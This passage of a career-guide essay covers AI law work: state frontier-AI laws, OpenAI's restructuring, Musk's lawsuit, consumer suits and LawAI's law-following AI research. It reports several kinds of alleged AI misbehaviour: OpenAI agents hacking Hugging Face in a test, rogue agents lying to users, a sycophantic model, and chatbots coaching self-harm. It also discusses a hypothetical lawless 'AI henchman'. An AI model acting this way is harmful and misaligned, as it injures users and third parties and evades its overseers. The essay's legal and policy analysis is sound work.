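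Congress remains the bigger danger to the state laws. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework, and the companies it speaks for would have a strong reason to accept modest federal rules in return for an end to state ones. Any such deal would now need Democratic votes, and Wiener will be able to vote on whether to override his own law. If a deal passed, some state jobs would disappear, though federal officials would probably want people who had already run a reporting system. The RAISE Act partly allows for federal rules, since New York's office can accept them as an alternative way to report incidents, according to Davis Polk.

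Critics also say these laws mostly require companies to do what they were already doing. Cal OES concedes much of this on its website, where it says that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks as "an industry best practice", but adds that not all of them reported enough or did so consistently. The critics are largely right about the content of the frameworks, since SB 53 lets the companies set the standards.

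They are less convincing about the law's effect. Under SB 53, a large developer that ignores its published framework risks an investigation and a fine, whereas a company can abandon a voluntary promise when a rival gets ahead. Before the law, the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk assessments would have brought only bad publicity. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers also go beyond what most companies had promised. But because the maximum fine is $1 million, the law's effect depends largely on whether companies fear embarrassment and whether the attorney general's staff know enough to catch violations.

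80,000 Hours' general preference for federal work still holds for someone who could get either a state or a federal job, because only Congress can bind every state and the federal government controls chips and military AI. State jobs give people responsibility sooner, but their advocates can understate the drawbacks. Legislative staff often work very long hours during the session, some are employed only for the session, and contacts in Albany or Sacramento may not help much in Washington.

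The best opportunities now are probably in New York, at DIGIT and in the attorney general's new unit. Both are hiring before anyone has settled how the law will work in practice, so the first people they hire will have the most say in it.

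## OpenAI's restructuring: company staff, attorneys general and public-interest lawyers

Before SB 53 took effect, two state attorneys general had already used charity law to change how a frontier AI company governs itself. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, which came to control a company valued at $300 billion by April 2025. OpenAI's leaders wanted to loosen the charity's control. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed this on conditions that affect who can stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

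### What a charity's directors owe

A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its purpose. They must inform themselves before making decisions (the duty of care) and put the charity's interests before their own (the duty of loyalty). Delaware's highest court held in 1991 that the directors of a charity with a limited purpose also have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

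Donors gave the charity about $130 million, which was far too little to train frontier models. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investment. The charity's board controlled the company. Investors could earn profits only up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the charity.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then took him back within days. Most press coverage was about Altman. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argued in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (2024) that journalists should have paid more attention to OpenAI's charity, because the whole structure existed to serve the charity's purpose.

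A year later OpenAI announced that it would turn the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The corporation would run the business, while the charity would own shares in it and fund projects in health, education and science. Directors of such a corporation have to consider its social purpose, but Tech Policy Press explains that Delaware law lets them choose profit instead.

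OpenAI had a serious reason for wanting to restructure. It told a court that its main competitors could all offer ordinary shares to investors and staff, and that some of its own investors could demand their money back if it didn't simplify its structure. If the company were failing, the charity that controls it would have little influence over how anyone builds AGI.

### Who could object

A charity's donors and the people it serves usually cannot sue its directors. ProMarket (2024) explains that donated money no longer belongs to the donor, so the right to sue (standing) is generally limited to fellow directors and the state attorney general. This protects charities from lawsuits by disappointed supporters, but a breach of duty may go unpunished if the attorney general is busy or uninterested. Aprill and Chan Loui warned in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that regulators with depleted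 budgets would find it hard to step in.

OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware because it is incorporated there, and Rob Bonta of California because it operates and holds assets there. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

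There are a few exceptions. A donor can write a right to sue into the terms of a gift. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, said in *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI* that a judge could also appoint a "special interest party" if the attorney general seemed to be neglecting the public's interest. Neither was much use to the campaigners opposing the plan, so they mostly tried to persuade Jennings and Bonta.

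### Money or control

The campaigners had different goals. The San Francisco Foundation and other California nonprofits petitioned Bonta to move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. They cited California's requirement in the 1990s that the many nonprofit health providers becoming for-profit companies fund new foundations with the full value of their assets. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* had also suggested a payment to a charitable foundation.

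The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025) argued that no payment could make up for losing control of a leading AI company. It compared the restructuring to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. It asked Jennings and Bonta to stop the restructuring and keep the charity in charge.

The letter's remedy was better for reducing long-term risk, because a rich foundation could pay for a lot of safety research but could not delay the release of a model. The petitioners' remedy made more sense for anyone who thought the charity had already lost control in practice and should at least recover its money.

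Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, was listed first on the letter. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that he was worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created". Nine other former OpenAI employees, law professors, three Nobel laureates, and Nathan Calvin and Sunny Gandhi of Encode also signed.

Tyler Whitmer signed on behalf of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which he founded after working as a commercial litigator. LASST works through American courts and public advocacy, mainly on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. It is one of very few employers where a litigator can work on those risks full time.

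### The work of the two states' lawyers

Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, before most of the campaigning began. Few state charity lawyers have had to value a frontier AI company, so her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Her staff focused on whether the charity's safety mission would still come first, and whether the charity would keep control and get a fair financial deal.

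In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control. The Delaware Department of Justice says this followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The lawyers then spent several months negotiating what control would mean. Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on Bonta's behalf. Delaware issued a formal statement that it did not object.

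The open letter had listed six safeguards that the original plan put at risk. The table shows what happened to them.

| Safeguard in the old structure | After October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Kept for safety and security, where the company's directors may consider only the mission. On other matters they can weigh it against profit |
| Attorneys general can enforce the directors' duty to the mission | Kept for the charity's directors. California can also go to court over its agreement |
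| Investors' profits have a cap | Lost. The charity got about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if its value rises enough |
| Most directors are independent | Kept for the company's board |
| AGI belongs to the charity | Lost. The company can sell it, and Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI, and help it instead | Unclear. The company will publish and use the charter that contains this promise, but neither state's terms mention the promise itself |

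The charity can also appoint and remove the company's directors. The charity's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

California's lawyers also secured continuing oversight. Senior company staff must be available to meet them every quarter, and members of the charity's board must be available twice a year. The charity has to give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. Bonta's office can hire experts to review such a change at OpenAI's expense, which partly eases the worry about budgets.

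OpenAI's first promise in the California agreement is to keep its headquarters in the state. This has little to do with humanity's interest in AGI, but an elected attorney general also has to please local voters.

### What critics think was lost

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the company. The board tried once, when it dismissed Altman, but he was back within days, which on balance supports Weissman's point.

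Whitmer's view was more mixed. He thought the result was much better than the December 2024 plan, but a bad deal compared with what OpenAI had promised at its founding. He most regretted that the charity had lost its exclusive claim to AGI. He also worried that the safety committee would not dare to block a product worth billions. When he said this in November 2025, the committee had four part-time volunteers and no permanent staff.

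Another weakness of the agreement is that the charity keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. California would probably get its 21 days' notice, but that is very little time to prepare a court case against a company this large.

Jennings, Bonta and their staff probably had more influence over OpenAI than anyone else outside the company. OpenAI dropped a plan its investors wanted, and the two attorneys general had the legal power to force it to. The campaigners' contribution is harder to measure. The letter reached the attorneys general only weeks before OpenAI changed course, but Jennings had been reviewing the plan for six months by then. Whitmer believes that public pressure gave the states the confidence to take on a rich opponent. He may be right, though he has an interest in thinking so. In its second letter, the coalition also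 pointed out that the company's directors would have no duty to put the mission before investors, and the final terms gave them that duty for safety decisions.

A charity lawyer in either attorney general's office would have been hard to replace in 2025, but nobody could have planned a career around that. Charity law gives states no similar power over Anthropic, Google or Meta, because no charity controls them. The remaining work is to check that OpenAI keeps its promises, and a lawyer who understands both charities and AI could do it very well. Working as the safety committee's own lawyer or analyst might matter even more, but it's not clear that such jobs exist yet. The charity could create them, because California's agreement entitles it to staff and resources from the company.

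### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and now runs a competitor, tried to enforce the charity's purpose himself. His lawyers argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had betrayed it. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop the restructuring while the case continued. She called whether a trust existed "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, but offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake.

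OpenAI (2025) then asked the judge to dismiss the trust claim, arguing that Musk had no standing because his cash donations had passed through an intermediary. She rejected this argument in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*).

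In May a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). No court has decided whether OpenAI broke its promises. Musk had wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages and Altman's removal from the board. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that he promised to appeal. The judge suggested that he would struggle, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence.

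Two outside groups tried to influence the case. Encode (2024) filed a brief supporting an injunction to halt the restructuring while the judge was deciding whether to grant one. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton backed the brief, and the judge accepted it. In April 2025, after she had ruled on the injunction, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig offered a brief from twelve former OpenAI employees (Fortune, 2025). They knew far more about OpenAI than Encode did, but the judge turned their brief down because it didn't help her with the question she was then considering.

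The lawsuit did make some useful documents public, and a suit can help other people make their case in this way even if it fails. For example, the open letter quotes a 2015 email in which Altman discussed putting AI technology in the hands of a nonprofit. Musk's lawyers had made the email public by attaching it to their complaint.

It also gave OpenAI's lawyers a way to demand information from critics. Calvin's employer, Encode, was one of at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas, along with LASST and the San Francisco Foundation, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. OpenAI could fairly ask whether a competitor was funding its critics, but demanding Calvin's messages about SB 53 was much harder to justify. Answering a subpoena is easy for a large company, but it may take a nonprofit's handful of staff weeks that they would otherwise spend on a bill.

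### What company lawyers and policy staff do

OpenAI's in-house staff worked on the other side of most of these disputes. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta in May, the company wrote that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Renny Hwang, OpenAI's deputy general counsel, signed the agreement with California.

Day to day, in-house lawyers usually negotiate contracts with customers and data centres, check that products comply with privacy and consumer law, answer regulators and decide whether incidents must be reported. Policy staff follow bills, brief executives, prepare testimony and bargain with legislators' aides. Some lawyers and policy staff also help write the safety framework that SB 53 requires, which is probably the work most closely connected to long-term risk.

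AI companies pay far more than government. In 2025, job adverts from OpenAI and Anthropic typically offered lawyers and experienced policy staff roughly $200,000 to $350,000 a year, well above the pay at New York's AI oversight office. Company staff also get shares. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $1 trillion, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, so an early employee's shares could easily be worth more than their salary.

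### Whether to take a company job

Holden Karnofsky has made one of the better arguments for working at AI companies, though he listed such jobs as having "major pros and cons". He wrote in Cold Takes that a company which is both careful and among the leaders could test its own models for signs of danger, warn the world if it found any, and use its credibility to lobby for standards that apply to everyone. He admitted that a company would find it very hard to be careful while staying ahead. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president, so he is not neutral.

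The most convincing part of this argument is that company staff can see unreleased models and internal test results, while outside investigators such as METR usually see only what the company agrees to show them. An employee may therefore be the first to notice a problem. Company policy staff can also help a law pass. For example, Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 made it harder for other developers to call the bill unworkable.

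The open letter's signatories, ten of whom had worked at OpenAI, gave several reasons for distrusting the company. They accused it of supporting regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. They also said it had broken a promise to give a fifth of its computing power to its AGI safety team, and had pressured departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, left in 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign such an agreement, although he expected this to cost him his shares. OpenAI later abandoned the policy. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. Few people would give up that much money to stay free to speak, and employees who stay may also find it easier to believe the company is being careful when their savings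 depend on the company.

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after about six years, most recently as senior adviser on readiness for AGI, because he wanted to be more independent and to publish more freely. He then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits of frontier developers. His career is evidence both for and against working at an AI company, since he had to leave to say what he wanted but would probably know less about what an auditor should ask for if he had never worked at OpenAI. The former employees who signed the open letter were also useful to the campaign largely because of what they had learned at the company.

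Some employees do object while still at the company. When news of the subpoenas broke in October 2025, Joshua Achiam, who then led mission alignment at OpenAI, criticised them publicly and said he might be risking his career. OpenAI did not withdraw the subpoenas in response.

In-house lawyers are less free than other staff to give early warning of risks. They owe confidentiality to the company as their client, and California's professional rules let them break it only in narrow circumstances, chiefly to prevent a crime likely to kill or seriously injure someone. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but a worried lawyer would still need independent legal advice before going to a regulator. The job is therefore probably a poor choice for someone who mainly wants to provide early warning.

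Critics also worry that careful employees make a company look more trustworthy than it is. An official who knows and respects a company's policy director may check its claims less thoroughly. This effect is hard to measure, and it does real harm only if the director has little influence inside the company.

The value of a company job depends mostly on what the person in it can decide. Someone who writes the safety framework, or advises the people who approve releases, could do a lot of good, particularly if the next-best candidate would care less about catastrophic risk. A lobbyist or litigator has to argue for the company's position even when it is wrong, and well-paid jobs like these attract plenty of qualified applicants. A person considering a company job could ask what the team has done when safety and a launch date conflicted, who can overrule it, and what they would have to sign when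 they leave. Having enough savings to resign would also help.

### Suing over harm to users

Lawyers can also pressure AI companies by suing them for harm that has already happened. In November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits against OpenAI on behalf of teenagers and adults, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits.

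State attorneys general have similar complaints. In June 2026 New York Attorney General Letitia James subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states for records on sycophancy, its treatment of children and its handling of health data. On October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company under its own state's consumer protection laws. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

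The eight states say that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others, and that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests its models. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI points to its protections for teenagers, which include parental controls and reminders to take breaks. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) also quotes its spokesman, who wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

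Most of this, like the reminders to take a break, has little to do with catastrophic risks such as a model helping to make a biological weapon. But Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue agents that hacked other companies and lied to users. Idaho's lawyers wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". That phrase will probably attract more publicity than it helps the case, since consumer law is about what a company told its customers and what happened to them.

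The claim about testing is more relevant. If a court finds that OpenAI exaggerated its safety tests, every developer will have a reason to be more careful about what it says, including about tests for hacking and biological weapons. The states' lawyers can also demand internal records, which may show how the company weighs safety against launch dates. The sums are large enough to matter, and can be far larger than SB 53's fines. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children.

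These suits are limited because somebody usually has to get hurt first. That works reasonably well for frequent, small-scale harms, because companies can learn from the early cases. It works badly for a disaster that happens once, and no company could pay for the worst disasters. Legal scholars have proposed ways around these problems, but the October suits do not depend on those proposals.

Attorneys general can also act before anyone is hurt. After the Hugging Face breach, fifteen of them sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it preserve its records, protect employees who report dangers and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the states, five of which sued in October. The letter cannot force OpenAI to comply, but its demands are much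 closer to the concerns of people who worry about losing control of AI.

Lawyers can join this work in an attorney general's consumer protection division or at a private firm. For its suit over an AI chatbot, Kentucky hired an outside firm that had helped lead the litigation over opioids and social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. A few years of ordinary consumer or product liability cases are good preparation for either route. The work suits people from both parties, since Democrats negotiated OpenAI's restructuring and Republicans brought most of the October suits. But most attorneys general are elected, and a successor may prefer to bring other cases.

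## The Institute for Law and AI and the path through legal research

Lawyers who sue AI companies have to use existing laws, most of which predate AI agents. Legal researchers try to work out how the law should change, usually without knowing whether anyone will use their answers. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank with bases in Washington and in Cambridge, England, employs people to do this research full time.

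### From future generations to AI

LawAI began as the Legal Priorities Project. The idea came from the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School, part of a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. *Introducing the Legal Priorities Project*, the 2020 launch announcement, dates the idea to autumn 2018. Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez started the project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo gave it two rounds of funding.

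The founders thought legal scholars should choose their subjects more deliberately. Winter told the podcast Hear This Idea (2021) that he wanted to take the world's biggest problems and ask what law could do about them, rather than look for the biggest problems within law. He added that people could rank problems without giving special weight to future generations, as long as they explained their assumptions.

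The project looked for very important problems that few legal scholars were working on and that research could help solve. When a reader suggested nuclear weapons, a team member replied that the subject might not be neglected enough. *Legal Priorities Research*, the agenda that Winter, Schuett and colleagues published in 2021, focused on AI, synthetic biology, institutional design, and research on how to set priorities. It left space and animal law for later. The launch announcement had also included extreme climate risks, but the agenda's four main areas did not, perhaps because so many lawyers already worked on climate change.

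Martínez and Winter also surveyed 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world. About 89% were professors, and 80% were at least somewhat liberal, according to a summary by Harris. They rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and how much it should. They wanted the law to protect people living in the far future two and a half to three times as much as they thought it does. That desired level was about the same as the protection they thought living people already get, according to the researchers' own account in Verfassungsblog's *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022).

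About 75% agreed that the law can feasibly and predictably influence the world at least 100 years from now, and 41% said the same about 1,000 years. More than half saw some legal basis for people living over a century from now to sue, although no court has let future generations do so.

These answers are better evidence of what law professors want than of what law can do. The professors know a lot about statutes but have no special ability to predict a statute's effects in 2125. Martínez and Winter suggested asking forecasters similar questions. The answers also depended on the wording. Harris notes that 55% thought environmental law could help people in the very distant future, although only 41% thought law in general could.

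A sceptical reader of the Verfassungsblog post made the more practical objection that legislators can do little more than write mission statements if they cannot say what would count as failing to protect the future. The Californian and New York laws on frontier AI mostly avoid this problem because they require companies to publish and report specific things now.

The project later dropped everything except AI and changed its name. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* explains that the team had come to see AI as the most important legal challenge of the time, and had found little rigorous research on it. Yet the surveyed academics were less confident that the law could help with AI than with any other problem they were asked about (56%, compared with 84% for climate change). They answered before ChatGPT made AI a familiar subject, so their doubts may not have lasted. But those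 doubts could also help explain the lack of research, since scholars sometimes neglect a problem because the law can do little about it.

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, who used to lead a policy team at OpenAI and is now LawAI's director of research, developed the institute's best-known idea. His 2022 online post *Law-Following AI 1* describes an AI system that rigorously obeys a set of human laws as if they applied to it the way they apply to a person.

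Three years later, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues published the full argument in the Fordham Law Review as *Law-Following AI* (2025). People commit many crimes using computers, they point out, and an AI agent that could do anything a person can do at a computer could commit the same crimes. Making the agent loyal to its user does not solve this, because the user may want to break the law. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its user. A skilled henchman would still obey many laws, but only where the risk of getting caught outweighed the benefit of breaking them.

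The danger is greatest in government. A human official may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison or disgrace. An AI agent might have none of these reasons to refuse, and lawsuits are a weak substitute because legal immunity often protects the state and its officials. In one of the article's scenarios, an AI hacking unit called Cyber SEAL Team Six kills a political candidate by steering a self-driving campaign bus off a bridge.

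O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders. They care most about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and about basic tort law, which covers wrongful harm to others. They do not insist that agents obey every law perfectly, and they accept that an agent might sometimes have to take a legal risk. For high-stakes uses such as government work, they suggest requiring anyone who wants to deploy an agent to show first that it follows the law.

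A developer could instead train an agent to behave ethically, but then the company's staff would have to choose the ethics. Such choices can be unpopular, as Google found in 2024 when its image generator, adjusted to show a more diverse range of people, produced racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Laws, by contrast, come from elected legislatures, and courts can settle disputes about their meaning. This is a good argument for law-following agents in a democracy, but in a dictatorship such an agent might help enforce laws against dissent.

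One critic of the 2022 post argued that an AI that follows human preferences will obey obviously good laws anyway. O'Keefe answered in *Law-Following AI 1* that most people would still rather live among agents that obey the law than agents that ignore it. His answer is persuasive mainly because nobody can yet guarantee that an AI has good preferences.

The most persistent objection is that this approach could let companies avoid responsibility. Under the article's proposal, the AI agent itself would have legal duties without becoming a legal person with rights. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report a recurring concern that talk of an AI's duties would distract people from the developer's. An AI can't pay damages or go to prison, so any real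 penalty has to fall on a person or a company.

The reply is that the agent's duties would add to the developer's. The developer would still have to make sure its agents followed the law, and victims could still sue. There is also a technical reason to give the agent duties. An employer is automatically liable for what an employee does at work only if the employee has done something wrong. To apply that rule to AI, a court needs some way to say that the agent did wrong. Critics sometimes object that an AI is just a tool, like a knife. O'Keefe and his co-authors respond that if a knife could tell it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to.

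This mostly answers the objection in legal theory. But a company's lawyers might still tell a jury that the agent had acted on its own, so a statute would need to rule out that defence.

Another objection is that many crimes require intent, and scholars disagree about whether an AI can intend anything. Courts already infer people's intentions from their actions, and could infer an agent's from its instructions and written reasoning. Some workshop participants also doubted that duties without any rights would be fair or workable. According to the proceedings, an agent accused of breaking the law might need a few rights, such as a right to a lawyer. In a critical review, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) found a partial precedent in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities that are not legal persons.

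A bigger problem is getting an agent to obey laws it understands. AI models have become good at legal reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while its o3 model earned several A+ grades in 2025. Since at least February 2025, OpenAI's published rules have required its models to comply with applicable laws. OpenAI's agents still hacked Hugging Face during a test in 2026. They may not have had the usual safeguards, but the breach shows that a written rule isn't enough by itself.

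### Traces in company policy and law

Several companies and legislators have adopted similar ideas, but nobody has shown that they got them from LawAI. Anthropic's 2023 principles for its Claude models included avoiding answers associated with illegal activity. These principles and OpenAI's rules predate the Fordham article, which cites them as evidence that the approach is practical.

California's vetoed SB 1047 counted certain harms as critical if a model caused them by doing something that would be a crime for a human. SB 53 similarly defines catastrophic risk to include a model doing something, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. These tests only help determine which risks a developer must deal with, and neither requires the model to refuse an illegal order.

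The closest match is in the second draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI. It listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies that developers should consider, and defined it partly as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in a similar position would have. This is very close to O'Keefe's 2022 definition. He and his co-authors quote the draft but do not say that they suggested the wording.

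Official bodies have noticed the idea. A British government research agency supported the Cambridge workshop. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, featured the article by O'Keefe and colleagues on a website about its projects. This is a respectable result for such a new legal theory, but no legislature has required AI agents to refuse illegal orders.

### The jobs

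A **research fellow** spends weeks or years on a few questions and usually writes articles or policy briefs. An **adviser to legislators** works faster and has less choice of subject. Someone may ask whether a draft bill's definition of a frontier developer would survive a court challenge, and the adviser has to suggest better wording. LawAI's American team does this kind of work, and its European team concentrates on the AI Act and the code of practice. Its third team, Legal Frontiers, works on longer-term ideas such as law-following AI.

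LawAI also consults for governments, nonprofits and companies. It says it takes its independence seriously and has no party affiliation. Even so, a legislator seeking its advice on an AI bill could reasonably ask whether its clients include any AI developers.

A **law professor** teaches, publishes and can advise or testify on the side. Tenure makes it much easier to criticise a powerful company or government. Several of the people behind LawAI have taken this route, including Winter, who teaches at Cambridge, and Martínez, who is at the University of Chicago.

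A **clerk** works for a judge, usually for a year or two soon after law school, researching cases and helping to draft opinions. A clerk for Judge Gonzalez Rogers during Musk's lawsuit might have had some influence on an important AI case, but nobody can plan to get a case like that. For most people, a clerkship is useful mainly as career capital. Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's director of US policy, clerked for a federal appeals court.

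LawAI offers three summer fellowships for 2027, which mostly suit lawyers and law students. General policy fellowships are open to a wider range of people.

| Track | Weekly pay | Help with moving | Place | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law and policy | $2,000 | $10,000 | Washington, with few exceptions | People with US legal training or similar professional experience |
| EU law | £1,000 | £7,000 | Cambridge, with few exceptions | People with formal legal training, preferably in EU law |
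| Legal Frontiers | $1,800 in the US, £1,000 in Britain or the EU | Possible extra payments | Mainly remote | Mostly lawyers, plus exceptional people from other fields |

The American and Legal Frontiers fellowships run for ten weeks from June 14, and applications close on January 29, 2027. A fellow who moves to Washington would receive $30,000 in total. Even someone about to start law school can apply for the American track. Applicants to either fellowship don't need experience in AI law. According to LawAI, they fill in a short form, complete a recorded interview of about 20 minutes and then talk to a researcher.

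LawAI says former Legal Frontiers fellows have gone on to the US Commerce Department, the European AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and AI companies. It does not say how many, and the fellows might have got such jobs without the fellowship. Open Philanthropy gave the project $75,000 for an earlier version of the summer programme.

### Becoming a law professor

American law schools rarely hire professors straight from legal practice. Candidates commonly spend a year or two as visiting assistant professors or law school fellows, which gives them time to publish articles before they apply for permanent jobs, though they often have to teach as well.

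In 2026, LawAI created an alternative, the Law & AI Academic Fellowship, which pays $130,000 a year for two years, with a possible third. Fellows don't have to teach, and they get an academic mentor, practice interviews and at least $10,000 a year for travel and professional development. They can work from almost anywhere but must spend a month each year with LawAI's staff in Washington or Cambridge. Applications closed on July 31.

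LawAI says successful candidates probably have excellent law school grades and some mix of a clerkship, legal practice, law journal work and publications. Fellows who want teaching experience have to arrange it with a university, which could be a disadvantage when a hiring committee compares them with someone who has already taught a first-year contracts class.

Because donors pay for the fellowship, LawAI promises that donors cannot choose fellows or control what they write. Fellows can publish without LawAI's approval, disagree with it publicly and refuse consulting work. These protections are strong once a fellow has the job, but, as with the Horizon Fellowship, the hiring process could favour people who already share the organisation's concerns. LawAI chooses fellows partly for their research interests, and some of its employees who help with hiring are also donors.

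The main competing post is the University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Risk Governance Fellow*, a one-year position that the school may renew for a second year. It also prepares people for the academic job market. The school advertises a "nationally competitive" salary but does not give a figure. Yonathan Arbel, who leads the school's AI programme, co-wrote the law-following AI workshop report, so an applicant to both places may meet some of the same people.

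### Whether anyone uses legal scholarship

LawAI says its advice has been central to American debates about AI policy and has "significantly shaped" how the EU applies its rules. It does not name a clause or decision that its staff changed, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Advisers often keep such work confidential, so the omission does not mean the claim is false.

California has a better-documented example of expert advice that became law. SB 53's transparency rules drew on the report of the group that Cuéllar helped lead. But that report had advantages that most law review articles lack. The governor had asked for it, a legislator had a bill ready, and two of the group's three leaders were computer scientists.

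Articles that nobody asked for can also matter, but it may take decades. *Legal scholarship*, an online post about which legal research has had the most impact, gives the example of an 1890 article in which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a right to privacy. Opinions in later cases cited it, including *Griswold v. Connecticut* in 1965, in which the Supreme Court ruled that states could not ban married couples from using contraception. Brandeis had become a Supreme Court justice in the meantime. But a citation doesn't prove agreement. Justice Hugo Black cited the article in his *Griswold* dissent and complained that the majority had turned an argument about private lawsuits into a constitutional right.

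Many judges and lawyers think most legal scholarship is no use to them. In 2011 Chief Justice John Roberts joked that a typical law review article would be about Kant's influence on the law of evidence in eighteenth-century Bulgaria. Even useful work can arrive at the wrong time, as Lessig's rejected brief in Musk's lawsuit did.

Work on law-following AI has so far kept slightly ahead of events. O'Keefe's first posts came four years before the Hugging Face breach, and the full article came ten months before it. In May 2025, ahead of journal publication, O'Keefe and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale published a short version for policymakers, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025). But there is still no agreed list of laws for an agent to follow, and no accepted way to test whether it follows them. According to the workshop report itself, the research may not be able to keep up with AI.

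Legal research is most likely to change a law when the researcher also talks to the people drafting it, which is roughly how LawAI tries to work. Someone who expects the important decisions to be made within a few years would probably do more as an adviser than by training to be a professor. Someone who spends two years in an academic fellowship starting in 2027 would not begin a permanent job until about 2029, and would usually wait several more years for tenure.

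Established law professors don't face that delay. Legal Frontiers accepts them as summer fellows, and a professor of administrative or criminal law who spends ten weeks on AI could start advising legislators almost immediately.

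## The Geneva talks on autonomous and biological weapons

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so any one of 128 governments can block a decision. In November 2026 Russia and the United States used that power to stop a large majority from opening negotiations on a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention also works by consensus, and it has never had inspectors.

### Thirteen years of talks

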